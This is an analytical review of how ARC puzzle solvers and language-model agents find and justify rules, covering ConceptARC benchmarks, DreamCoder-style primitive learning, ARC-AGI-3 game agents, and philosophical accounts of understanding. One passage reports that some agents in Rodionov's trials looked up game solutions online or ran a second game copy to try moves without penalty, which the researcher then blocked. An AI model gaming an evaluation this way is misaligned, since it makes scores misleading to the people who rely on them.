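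Their own method found the intended program in all 157 tasks. It looks for a situation in which the remaining programs behave differently and asks the user a multiple-choice question about it, such as whether a table should end up with one row per person or one per person and date. A solver working on a static ARC puzzle has no user to ask, but a player of ARC-AGI-3 can at least experiment. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system for those games that writes a Python model of the game and tests it against everything observed so far. A separate critic then checks the programs that pass for numbers that hold only for one layout and generalisations the evidence doesn't support. If the existing observations can't settle a doubt, the system keeps it as an open hypothesis and proposes a move that would test it.

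## Whether a found rule carries over to new cases and new puzzles

A correct answer on one or two test grids is weak evidence of how far the solver's rule carries over. Suppose a solver has worked out that a puzzle's output is the colour of the topmost stripe. It can apply this rule to new grids with stripes. It can also use the idea of "topmost" in a new puzzle, such as one whose output is the topmost object. If it can act, it can create a new case, for instance by moving the top stripe to the bottom and seeing whether the answer changes.

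A symbolic solver's program gets every new grid in a puzzle right if it expresses the intended rule. Otherwise, it fails on grids where the pattern it relies on does not hold. A new puzzle needs a new program, so the solver can reuse only the parts from which it builds programs. On the mental-model view, someone who understands should also succeed on unfamiliar puzzles.

### The 2020 contest solvers on varied puzzles

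Odouard and Mitchell ran the earliest direct test, on the symbolic solver that was runner-up in the 2020 contest. They took puzzles it had solved, identified the concept a person would probably have used, and wrote new puzzles on that concept. The solver had solved a puzzle in which every object moves to a red boundary, but it got only one of 12 new "boundary" puzzles right, with three guesses at each. One of the new puzzles required moving the objects to the nearest side of the grid, and another required finding the one horizontal stripe that reaches a blue line. The solver did somewhat better on "top" and "bottom", getting 4 out of 14. Odouard and Mitchell present these numbers only as an illustration of their method, and they didn't test any people.

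Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, extended the test to 16 concepts. They wrote ten puzzles for each concept by hand, with three test inputs per puzzle, and tried to make them easy for people. The puzzles on "sameness" show how much a concept can vary. In one, the solver keeps the objects with the same shape, and in another, the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, the solver copies both halves of a grid if they match, but only the left half if they don't.

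The study tested 415 people, the language model GPT-4, and the programs that came first and second in the 2020 contest. Both programs searched for chains of hand-written grid operations, but the runner-up used a genetic search and had only 50 operations. The people and the AI systems all had three attempts at each test input.

| Concept | People | 2020 winner | 2020 runner-up | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
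| Above and below | 90% | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| Center | 94% | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Clean up | 97% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Complete shape | 85% | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| Count | 88% | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% | 7% |
| Extract objects | 86% | 43% | 43% | 3% |
| Filled and not filled | 96% | 73% | 43% | 17% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 91% | 43% | 10% | 27% |
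| Inside and outside | 91% | 57% | 10% | 10% |
| Move to boundary | 91% | 37% | 30% | 20% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| Same and different | 88% | 53% | 17% | 17% |
| Top and bottom, flat | 95% | 60% | 57% | 23% |
| Top and bottom, stacked | 93% | 50% | 3% | 20% |
| Average | 91% | 51% | 28% | 19% |

The runner-up solved 57% of the test inputs when "top" meant higher on the page, but 3% when it meant the upper shape in a stack. The winner extended lines to a boundary twice as reliably as it moved objects to one. Both solvers' results seem to have depended more on the operations their designers had written than on the concept behind each puzzle.

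Moskvichev and colleagues conclude that the solvers had failed to develop the abstractions that ARC is meant to test. The scores alone don't quite establish this, because a puzzle about "top" may also require the solver to crop or recolour something, and a solver that can't do that will fail however well it handles "top". The errors are better evidence. People often made near misses, such as copying an object to the right place but deleting the original. The winner's wrong answers were harder to interpret, and on the same copying puzzle its answer showed no sign of copying.

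These results are out of date, since FairlySymbolic has now solved almost all of the same puzzles. But its developers had extended it after studying its failures on those puzzles, so that score can't show whether it carries a concept over to new ones. The same additions also raised its score on ARC-AGI-1, which is better evidence that something carried over, though not to ARC-AGI-2.

### Ten test inputs for every puzzle

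*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptARC-100, a set ten times as large as ConceptARC. It has 100 new puzzles for each of the same 16 concepts, and each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The main tests used language models whose weights anyone can download, so they don't cover the strongest commercial models. The models gave grids directly and had one attempt at each test input.

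The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It did well on concepts that depend mostly on position, with 83% on "center" and 73% on "above and below". It scored much lower when it had to compare or count, with 40% on "order", 36% on "same and different" and 33% on "count". The counting puzzles may also be harder than the originals because they show the count as coloured stripes laid over the input.

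Testing a model on ten inputs per puzzle shows how reliably it applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input on 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.17%. If it had solved either all ten inputs or none on every puzzle, both figures would have been about 63%. If each input had carried an independent 63% chance of success, it would have solved at least one input on nearly every puzzle and all ten on about 1%. The actual results lie between these extremes, and on most puzzles the model had something that worked for some of the inputs but not all.

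Some of the failures may be mistakes in drawing the grid. A model that knew every rule but drew one grid in seven incorrectly would solve all ten inputs on only 21% of the puzzles. But it would solve 86% of the inputs on average, so evenly spread drawing mistakes can't explain the average of 63%. A solver that writes a program avoids this uncertainty because the program applies its rule in the same way to all ten inputs.

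The puzzles themselves were probably not at fault. Mondorf and colleagues checked by hand that the three demonstrations of each puzzle determined its rule, and at least one of the models solved all ten inputs on 68.88% of the puzzles. They also trained a small neural network, VARC, from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten inputs on 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so on 58.3%, more than any of the language models. Three demonstrations were enough for a human reviewer to see a single rule, but the network, which started without human concepts, evidently needed more to rule out partial rules and shortcuts that a person would probably never consider.

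### Puzzles made by short programs

A computer program generated the puzzles in ConceptARC-100 by combining a layout (such as a hollow rectangle with red cells around and inside it), a selector ("objects inside the rectangle") and an action ("turn them green"). Each concept restricts which combinations the program can use. Changing the selector to "objects above the rectangle" turns a puzzle about "inside and outside" into one about "above and below".

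Moskvichev and colleagues wrote their puzzles by hand because they didn't believe a machine could produce interesting, diverse variations on a concept without understanding it in a general way. But an independent annotator who looked at the machine-generated puzzles identified the intended concept in 96.75% of cases. Either the generator understands concepts such as "inside", or producing varied examples of a concept doesn't require understanding it.

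The second conclusion is more plausible, because people wrote the layouts, selectors and actions and decided which combinations belong to which concept. People also had to correct the 6.2% of puzzles that were inconsistent or ambiguous, because the generator could not detect these faults. The generator can express every puzzle in the original ConceptARC, which weakens one possible defence of the original doubt, that recombining a fixed stock of parts isn't the diversity Moskvichev and colleagues had in mind.

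This matters for symbolic solvers because rules in FairlySymbolic also pair a selector with an action. Every puzzle in the new set has a short solution in the generator's language. A solver that used this language would always have the intended rule in its search space, so a high score would mainly show that its language matched the generator's. A better test would use a solver whose designers had never seen the generator. No one appears to have published a symbolic solver's score on ConceptARC-100.

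### What the models group together

Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether the language models' internal activity was similar for puzzles on the same concept. They recorded a model's activity right after it had read all three demonstrations, and averaged it over eight different sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle. They then measured how often a puzzle's average activity was closer to that of another puzzle with the same label than to that of one with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

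In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with the same action were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for puzzles with the same concept and 57.7% for puzzles with the same selector. The figure for actions was still 71.6% when Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that looked alike, so visual similarity does not fully explain the grouping. The model grouped two puzzles about moving objects more readily than two puzzles about containment. VARC showed the same pattern more strongly, with 86.2% for actions and 70.8% for concepts.

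Grouping by concept may have beaten chance partly because half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "extend to boundary", are themselves actions. "Inside" mostly belongs to the selector, where the grouping was weakest. The models may still have had a concept of "inside". A model could record containment accurately even if containment had little effect on the overall distance between puzzles, and within one of VARC's clusters, puzzles about objects inside a region did separate from puzzles about objects outside one. Mondorf and colleagues have not yet tested whether the models use these groupings when they solve a puzzle. There is also no matching measurement for people, who might sort the puzzles by action too.

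### Turning repeated code into new primitives

If actions carry over most easily, a solver could try to collect them. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, collects parts of programs. It is a hybrid, since its programs are symbolic but a neural network guides the search for them.

In each cycle, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a batch of problems, then looks for parts that recur in the solutions. It may rewrite a program in an equivalent form if that exposes a shared part. It adds a part to its primitives if doing so reduces the total length of the solutions and the part's definition. Then it trains its network on solved problems and on random programs built from the enlarged set of primitives, so that the network learns which primitives a new problem is likely to need.

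Here is a constructed example, with 4 bits per symbol as in language A. Suppose the language has no primitive for "inside", and the solver has found these programs for three puzzles:

- yellow unreached spread edge input
- count unreached spread edge input
- crop unreached spread edge input

The three programs each start from the edge of the grid, spread through the empty cells and select those they never reached. One then colours the selected cells, one counts them and one cuts them out. Together the programs take 60 bits. Defining a new primitive, "enclosed", as "unreached spread edge" takes four symbols, or 16 bits, and shortens each program to three symbols. The total, including the definition, falls to 52 bits, so DreamCoder would adopt the primitive.

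As with "median" in language A, the new primitive also makes later rules that use it easier to find and more probable.

"Enclosed" does part of what a concept does, because the solver learned it from some puzzles and can use it in others. But it fails on a loop with a gap, as a hand-written primitive would. If later puzzles contained such loops, DreamCoder might learn a separate part for them, and its collection would not record that both parts are versions of "inside". DreamCoder would also adopt any run of symbols that recurred often enough, even if it recurred only because the puzzle designer liked a certain layout.

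The parts can, however, contain blanks. A part that means "enclosed, ignoring gaps of up to __ cells" would cover both kinds of loop, and once both kinds were common it could be shorter than two separate definitions. The three ConceptARC puzzles on "sameness" could share a part that means "these two have the same __", with the blank filled by shape, direction or contents. That comes close to what people mean by "same". The solver still has to work out how to fill the blank for each puzzle, and it can choose only from properties its language can express.

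The evidence from ARC is limited. Moskvichev and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which Andrzej Banburski and others gave a solver based on DreamCoder a small set of hand-written grid operations and trained it on a few puzzles about symmetry. The project shows that the method can run on ARC, but not that the parts it learns carry over to varied puzzles about the same concept. Lenton and colleagues found that saved programs did not measurably help language models with unfamiliar rules, but those were whole programs, and DreamCoder is designed to save parts of programs. A direct test would train DreamCoder on half of the puzzles in each ConceptARC group and test it on the rest.

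### Learning a game by playing it

Two rules may fit the demonstrations in a static puzzle equally well, as they did when BEN had to choose between size and height. In a game, a player might be able to push the largest object to the bottom and see which property matters. ARC-AGI-3 rewards players who choose such experiments well, because every action counts towards the score.

Language models that write symbolic models of the game do best at this. Purely symbolic solvers have few results here, and Case and Danger have so far published only design sketches for extending AlexNot to ARC-AGI-3.

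Schema, a system that Zeng and colleagues built around existing language models, first has the language model choose which objects, properties and relations in the grid to track. The model then writes a program for how these change with each action. Schema tests the program against the record of play, uses it to plan moves, and has the model revise it as new observations arrive. On the 25 public games, Schema scored 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are slightly inflated, because any game that scored below 80 got another run with a stronger model or more reasoning, and the better result counted.

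Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a similar agent that writes a Python model of each game. After every change to the model, the agent is supposed to replay all its past moves in it and check that the results match what it saw in the game. A separate tool carries out a plan one move at a time, compares each predicted screen with the real one, and stops at the first difference. With GPT-5.5, this agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

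A wrong rule can fit every past move, just as a wrong program can fit every demonstration, so replaying old moves may not expose it. Comparing the rule's predictions with the results of new moves is a stronger check, and each new level provides another. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked, just as a program can produce a correct grid with the wrong rule. The models also recognised what an action did locally but drew the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for a different one they knew from training.

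The same language model can score very differently depending on the software around it. These are results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official set-up, without tools | 13.3% |
| The same, with earlier reasoning kept and long histories summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Rodionov's later agent, with a program, simplification and replay checks | about 99% |

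A score of 100% requires a player to complete every level at least as efficiently as ARC Prize's human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether writing a program is what makes a rule carry over from level to level. The study compared four agents, adding one requirement at a time. The first only had to keep a description of the game in words, although it could still run small pieces of code. The second also had to maintain a program. The third also received regular requests to replace special cases with general rules, and the fourth also had to check its program against every past observation.

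With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept only a description in words did better than the one that also had to maintain a program. The agent with the full set of checks came first in all four main settings, though sometimes narrowly and at a much higher cost. Asking for simpler rules raised the score in three of the four settings, which modestly supports the idea that simpler rules carry over better. Each combination had only one run per game, so small differences may be due to chance. The results suggest that a program helps mainly because the agent can test it.

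With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, even the agent that described the game in words completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong enough language model therefore doesn't need a complete program to carry a rule from one level to the next. But these games were public before the model came out, and Rodionov didn't test it on hidden ones. In Rodionov's early trials, some agents tried to look up a game's solution on the web or started a second copy of the game to try out moves without a penalty. Rodionov then blocked both methods.

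ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in hidden games. The model represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes part of a note from one game, "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, the direction a hub is facing and the lengths of some mechanisms. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models, regards the notes as a vindication but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

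Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. The gap also appears with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for which Faisal gives 49.8% and 97.5%. Each model is the same in both set-ups, so the lower score doesn't mean it couldn't find the rules. OpenAI saw the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game again at every move when the official software discarded its reasoning.

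Astra's notes apparently recorded only part of what it understood about the game, and were useful mainly to a reader who still remembered the rest. If they had contained everything the model had worked out, losing the rest of its reasoning should have made little difference. One might more reasonably treat a symbolic solver's program as its understanding of a puzzle, since the program contains the whole rule and anyone can run it on a new grid.

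## Whether the system can tell why its answer is right

A solver can find the intended rule and apply it correctly to every new grid, yet give no sign of knowing why that rule is right. In the grey-bar puzzle, FairlySymbolic's program slides the smaller objects against the largest one and turns every non-background cell grey. A reader can work out from the program why a particular cell of the answer is grey, but the program contains no reason for preferring this rule to another that also fits the demonstrations.

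### Hills's six abilities

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing why something is true from understanding why. A child whose teacher tells her that ice floats because it is less dense than water knows why ice floats, but she may still not know whether it would float in alcohol, which is less dense than ice. Hills regards understanding why as a kind of intellectual know-how, a set of abilities that a person can use in the right circumstances. The table applies these abilities to the grey-bar puzzle.

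| Ability | What FairlySymbolic can do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Run and score a program that someone else wrote, but take in nothing in words |
| Explain in one's own words | Print its program |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Run the program on the test grid |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Run it on a grid with the dots or the bar moved |
| Supply the reason for a given conclusion | Search for a program that produces the given outputs |
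| Supply the reason for a similar conclusion | Search again from the beginning if, say, the dots turn red |

If the list is taken literally, the solver has the last four abilities, at least for puzzles where its search succeeds, and it runs its program more reliably than a person would. Hills also requires a person to believe both the conclusion and the reason, so anyone who denies that a program has beliefs will reject the comparison. But researchers can test the abilities without settling whether programs have beliefs.

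FairlySymbolic does worst at the parts of explanation that involve other people. It can't use a hint such as "watch what happens between the dots and the bar." Duéñez-Guzmán's team found that starting their search from a language model's attempt helped, but improving a draft program is different from following a reason. FairlySymbolic also can't reword an explanation, and can only print its selectors and actions again. *ARCANA* notes that different people may describe the same puzzle through different analogies and still mean the same rule. One person might compare the dots to iron filings near a magnet, and another to passengers pressing against a barrier, and either could try a new comparison if the listener looked puzzled.

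Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that how someone came by a belief matters for whether she knows something, but that what she has achieved matters for whether she understands it. On an account like this, it doesn't count against the solver that its program came from random variation. A critic who accepts this has to name an ability that the solver lacks.

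### Why this rule and not a rival

The ability these systems most plausibly lack is explaining why they chose one rule over another. "The output is 5 because 5 is in the middle" uses a rule to explain an output, but it doesn't explain why the rule is "return the middle code" rather than "return the median". Running the program doesn't help explain that either.

A solver using language A could truthfully report that it chose the middle-position program because that program takes 8 bits and the median program takes 12. But a solver using language B could give an equally true account of the opposite choice, so the comparison mostly reflects the design of the two languages. A person looking at the coloured cells has a better reason, which is that colours have no order and therefore no median. Her reason concerns the puzzle and would hold whatever language she wrote the rule in.

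Symbolic solvers can go some way towards giving reasons of this kind. FairlySymbolic penalises a program that works only because of a colour found in a single demonstration. That is a sensible reason to doubt a rule, but the developers thought of it and the solver only applies it. A solver that kept both colour-code programs could also search for a row on which they give different outputs, such as (6,3,9). The question-asking method of Barnaby and colleagues works in much this way. The solver could then report what evidence would decide between the two rules, which is a good part of knowing why one of them is right. In a static puzzle, though, the solver has no way to get that evidence.

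Even a complete explanation of why an answer is right would have to mention people at some point. When a puzzle in *ARCANA* left more than one rule open, its designers picked the one they considered most natural to humans and counted any other answer as wrong. The intended rule is then right partly because people find it natural. A solver with no information about people can't give that reason. Human solvers seldom have to give it, because they usually share the designers' sense of what is natural.

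### Readable reasons and possessed reasons

Case and Danger describe AlexNot's reasoning as "100% human-readable". This helps people, who can read the program to see how it explains the answer. It doesn't establish that the solver itself can tell why the answer is right, which is the point in dispute.

One reason to think the system can tell why its answer is right is that its program produces that answer. A language model may state one rule and use another, but the rule FairlySymbolic states is the program it runs. If someone changes "largest" to "smallest" in that program, the dots slide towards a different object. If having a reason means that the reason controls what one does, then the solver has a reason for its answer.

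This argument fails because a rule can control a system's output without being the system's own reason for it. The argument would imply that a music box has reasons for the notes it plays, since the pins on its cylinder control every note, and nobody thinks that. The rulebook in Searle's Chinese room controls the man's replies in the same way.

A reason might count as the system's own if the system can do something with the rule besides carrying it out, such as doubting it, comparing it with others or revising it. A music box can only play its pins. FairlySymbolic does slightly more, because it deletes rules from a finished program to see whether the rest still fits. The critic in *OPINE-World*, a system that relies on language models, does more still, because it questions programs that already fit. On this view, a system can have a reason to a greater or lesser degree, and researchers can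 measure how much it does with its rules.

The other answer is that the system must be aware of the reason as a reason. This requires more than the abilities Hills describes, and no further grid or printout will satisfy someone who holds this view. The demand is coherent, but it turns a question about puzzle solvers into one about machine consciousness, on which ARC provides no evidence.

Readable programs also affect when a person needs to trust the solver, and Queloz and Beckmann connect trust with understanding. If she can read a program and run it on new grids, she can judge the rule herself and doesn't have to trust the solver about that puzzle. She still needs to trust it about the next puzzle, which has no program yet. Whether she should depends on whether the solver chooses rules for good reasons, and the printed program doesn't contain those reasons.

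### Confidence as a partial answer

A solver that can't explain why it is right may still be able to estimate how likely it is to be right. AlexNot keeps several programs and weighs the answers they give. The same calculation for the two colour-code programs on the row (6,3,9) gives these results:

| Program language | Confidence in 3 (middle position) | Confidence in 6 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.1% | 5.9% |
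| B | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| A or B, equally likely | 48.5% | 51.5% |

A solver's confidence is only as reliable as the language it uses. The solver in the last row treats the language itself as unknown and adds up each rule's weight in both languages. The result is close to even odds, which fairly reflects what the two demonstrations establish. But someone still had to pick those two languages and make them equally likely. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, makes the general point that a model's assumption about uncertainty decides the answer where data are scarce, as they are in puzzles with only two or three demonstrations.

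A solver can also be completely confident in a correct answer without identifying the rule behind it. On the original test row, (3,6,9), both programs return 6, so the solver gives that answer 100% confidence in either language, even though it hasn't settled which rule is right.

The usual test of a system's confidence is whether it matches the system's accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. FairlySymbolic's results allow a rough check of a cruder signal, which is whether the system found a program that fits every demonstration. On ARC-AGI-2, it found such a program for ten of the 120 public evaluation puzzles and solved three. It almost always failed when it found no fit, but it also failed on at least seven of the ten puzzles it fitted, so a fit was weak evidence that the answer was right.

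A solver that judges how far to trust its fits by its past record can be overconfident. Up to two thirds of FairlySymbolic's fits on ARC-AGI-1 were right. At that rate, six or seven of those ten fits would have given correct answers, but at most three did.

Language models have a similar difficulty. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. In other domains, it followed how consistently each model would give the same answer. Yax and colleagues conclude that such training may not teach models to detect errors they make confidently.

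Those models were not symbolic systems, but weighted programs have the same weakness for a simpler reason. The weights measure how far the solver's own hypotheses agree. If its parser has merged two objects that the rule treats separately, every program in the collection may depend on the same mistake, and the solver will appear certain because the programs agree.

### What people can say about their own solutions

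If understanding requires being able to state a reason, people should be able to state theirs. Most experiments on human ARC solvers don't test whether they can. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 puzzles to a supervised group of 40 people, who solved about 90% of them, and an online group of 220, who solved about 80%. The researchers recorded every edit to the grids instead of asking for rules. But they excluded any puzzle that an online participant had solved without opening the examples, reasoning that the participant couldn't have learned the rule properly. Like Beger's team with machines, they did not accept a correct grid as sufficient evidence that a person had learned the rule.

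A person's rule is hard to recover from the grid alone. When LeGris and colleagues looked for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers, they found a median of two different programs per grid among the wrong grids they could explain. They also warn that such a program doesn't describe how the person arrived at the rule, and suggest having people think aloud. With a symbolic solver, a researcher can read the code and log the search.

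Some studies have asked people to state the rule in words. In *Fast and flexible* (2021), participants each attempted ten puzzles and wrote a description after their first answer, before learning whether it was correct. The order matters because someone who already knows her grid is right can invent a rule to fit it. *H-ARC* (2024) collected descriptions on a much larger scale, and asked for a second one when the first answer was wrong.

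In the rules that Beger and colleagues sorted, up to about 23% of people's correct grids came without a working rule, counting missing, vague and incorrect rules together. Boredom is a likelier explanation than poor English, since Moskvichev and colleagues, who collected the answers, chose participants fluent in English with these descriptions in mind. Paid participants gain little from carefully describing a grid they have already drawn, and a missing rule doesn't show that they couldn't have stated one.

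A stricter test is whether someone else can use the description to solve the puzzle. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva and colleagues (2021) had some participants describe ARC puzzles and others build the answer from the description and the test input, without seeing the demonstrations. At least one description worked for 88% of the 400 puzzles. This shows that ordinary language is adequate for most of these rules, though not how many people could write such a description. When a person can't state her rule, the reason usually isn't that the rule can't be put into words.

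People and language models also word their rules differently. Beger and colleagues counted terms in 2,456 human rules and in 261 to 363 rules from each model, all attached to correct grids. The human rules more often used terms such as objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often used cells, rows and values. They call the analysis preliminary because they chose the word lists partly by inspection. FairlySymbolic's programs would look human by this measure, since they are full of phrases such as "the largest object", but that would reflect the vocabulary its developers gave it. A very humanlike explanation from a symbolic solver therefore need not be evidence that it thinks in a humanlike way.

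FairlySymbolic always has a record of which demonstrations its program gets wrong, and in this respect it does better than people. LeGris and colleagues matched some human errors to programs that fit only some of the demonstrations. On the training puzzles, 41% of these errors fit the first one or more demonstrations the participant saw and none of the later ones, which is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that people stop checking too early.

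### The chicken-sexers

Hatcheries employ workers to sort day-old chicks by sex, a skill that takes long practice. Philosophers often discuss a version of this case in which the workers are nearly always right but can't say how they do it, and may even believe they are using sight when they are using smell. Philosophers who think knowledge requires only a reliable method hold that such a worker knows that a chick is male. Others say she doesn't, because she can't give a reason for her answer. On Hills's account, she could know this and still not understand why her answer is right.

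The psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported in 1987 that an experienced chicken-sexer could in fact point out where to look and which shapes to look for. They turned this into a short set of instructions for untrained people, whose accuracy on photographs rose from about 60% to 84%, roughly the level of professionals on the same pictures. Someone could therefore explain the basis for the judgments, even if many workers had never needed to.

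The imaginary chicken-sexer is a good model for a neural network that outputs ARC grids directly, because both answer reliably but can't state a rule for their answers. She is a poor model for a symbolic solver, which can always state its rule in full but can justify it only by its fit to the examples and its length.

### Asking the same of people and machines

Queloz and Beckmann discuss the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats understanding as practical mastery and would not look for anything behind it. In his view, a student of mathematics should practise the moves until he can make them, rather than wait for an inner light to go on. This removes the question of whether a machine possesses its reasons. But it doesn't automatically favour the solver, because the moves Brandom has in mind are inferences, which include giving reasons and answering challenges.

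Many people could not explain why their rule is better than every rival, but that alone is no reason to lower the standard for understanding. Most people don't understand quantum mechanics, and we don't conclude that understanding it takes less than physicists think. It would be unfair, though, to excuse a person who draws the right grid without explaining it and fault a machine for doing the same.

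However, there can be a good reason to treat the two differently. Queloz and Beckmann remark that some people who understand a subject very well give incomprehensible lectures on it. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence against understanding in someone who shows the other signs of it. A person who can't describe her rule may still recognise it when someone else does, reject a bad paraphrase, or see at once why a rival rule is silly. Hills's phrase "in the right circumstances" allows for such a person. FairlySymbolic has none of these abilities, because its developers gave it no way to take part in such exchanges.

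Language models can follow an explanation, restate it and argue against a rival one, but it is harder to establish that the reasons they give are the ones that produced the grid. Combining a language model with a program that researchers can run and edit would let them check the rule the model gives, but not why it chose that rule.

People, language models and the designers of symbolic solvers could all be asked the same question: given two rules that fit all the demonstrations, which is right, and what new grid would show it? The human studies asked participants to describe how the grids change, which is easier. Until someone asks people the harder question, it is unclear how many could answer it for a puzzle they had just solved.
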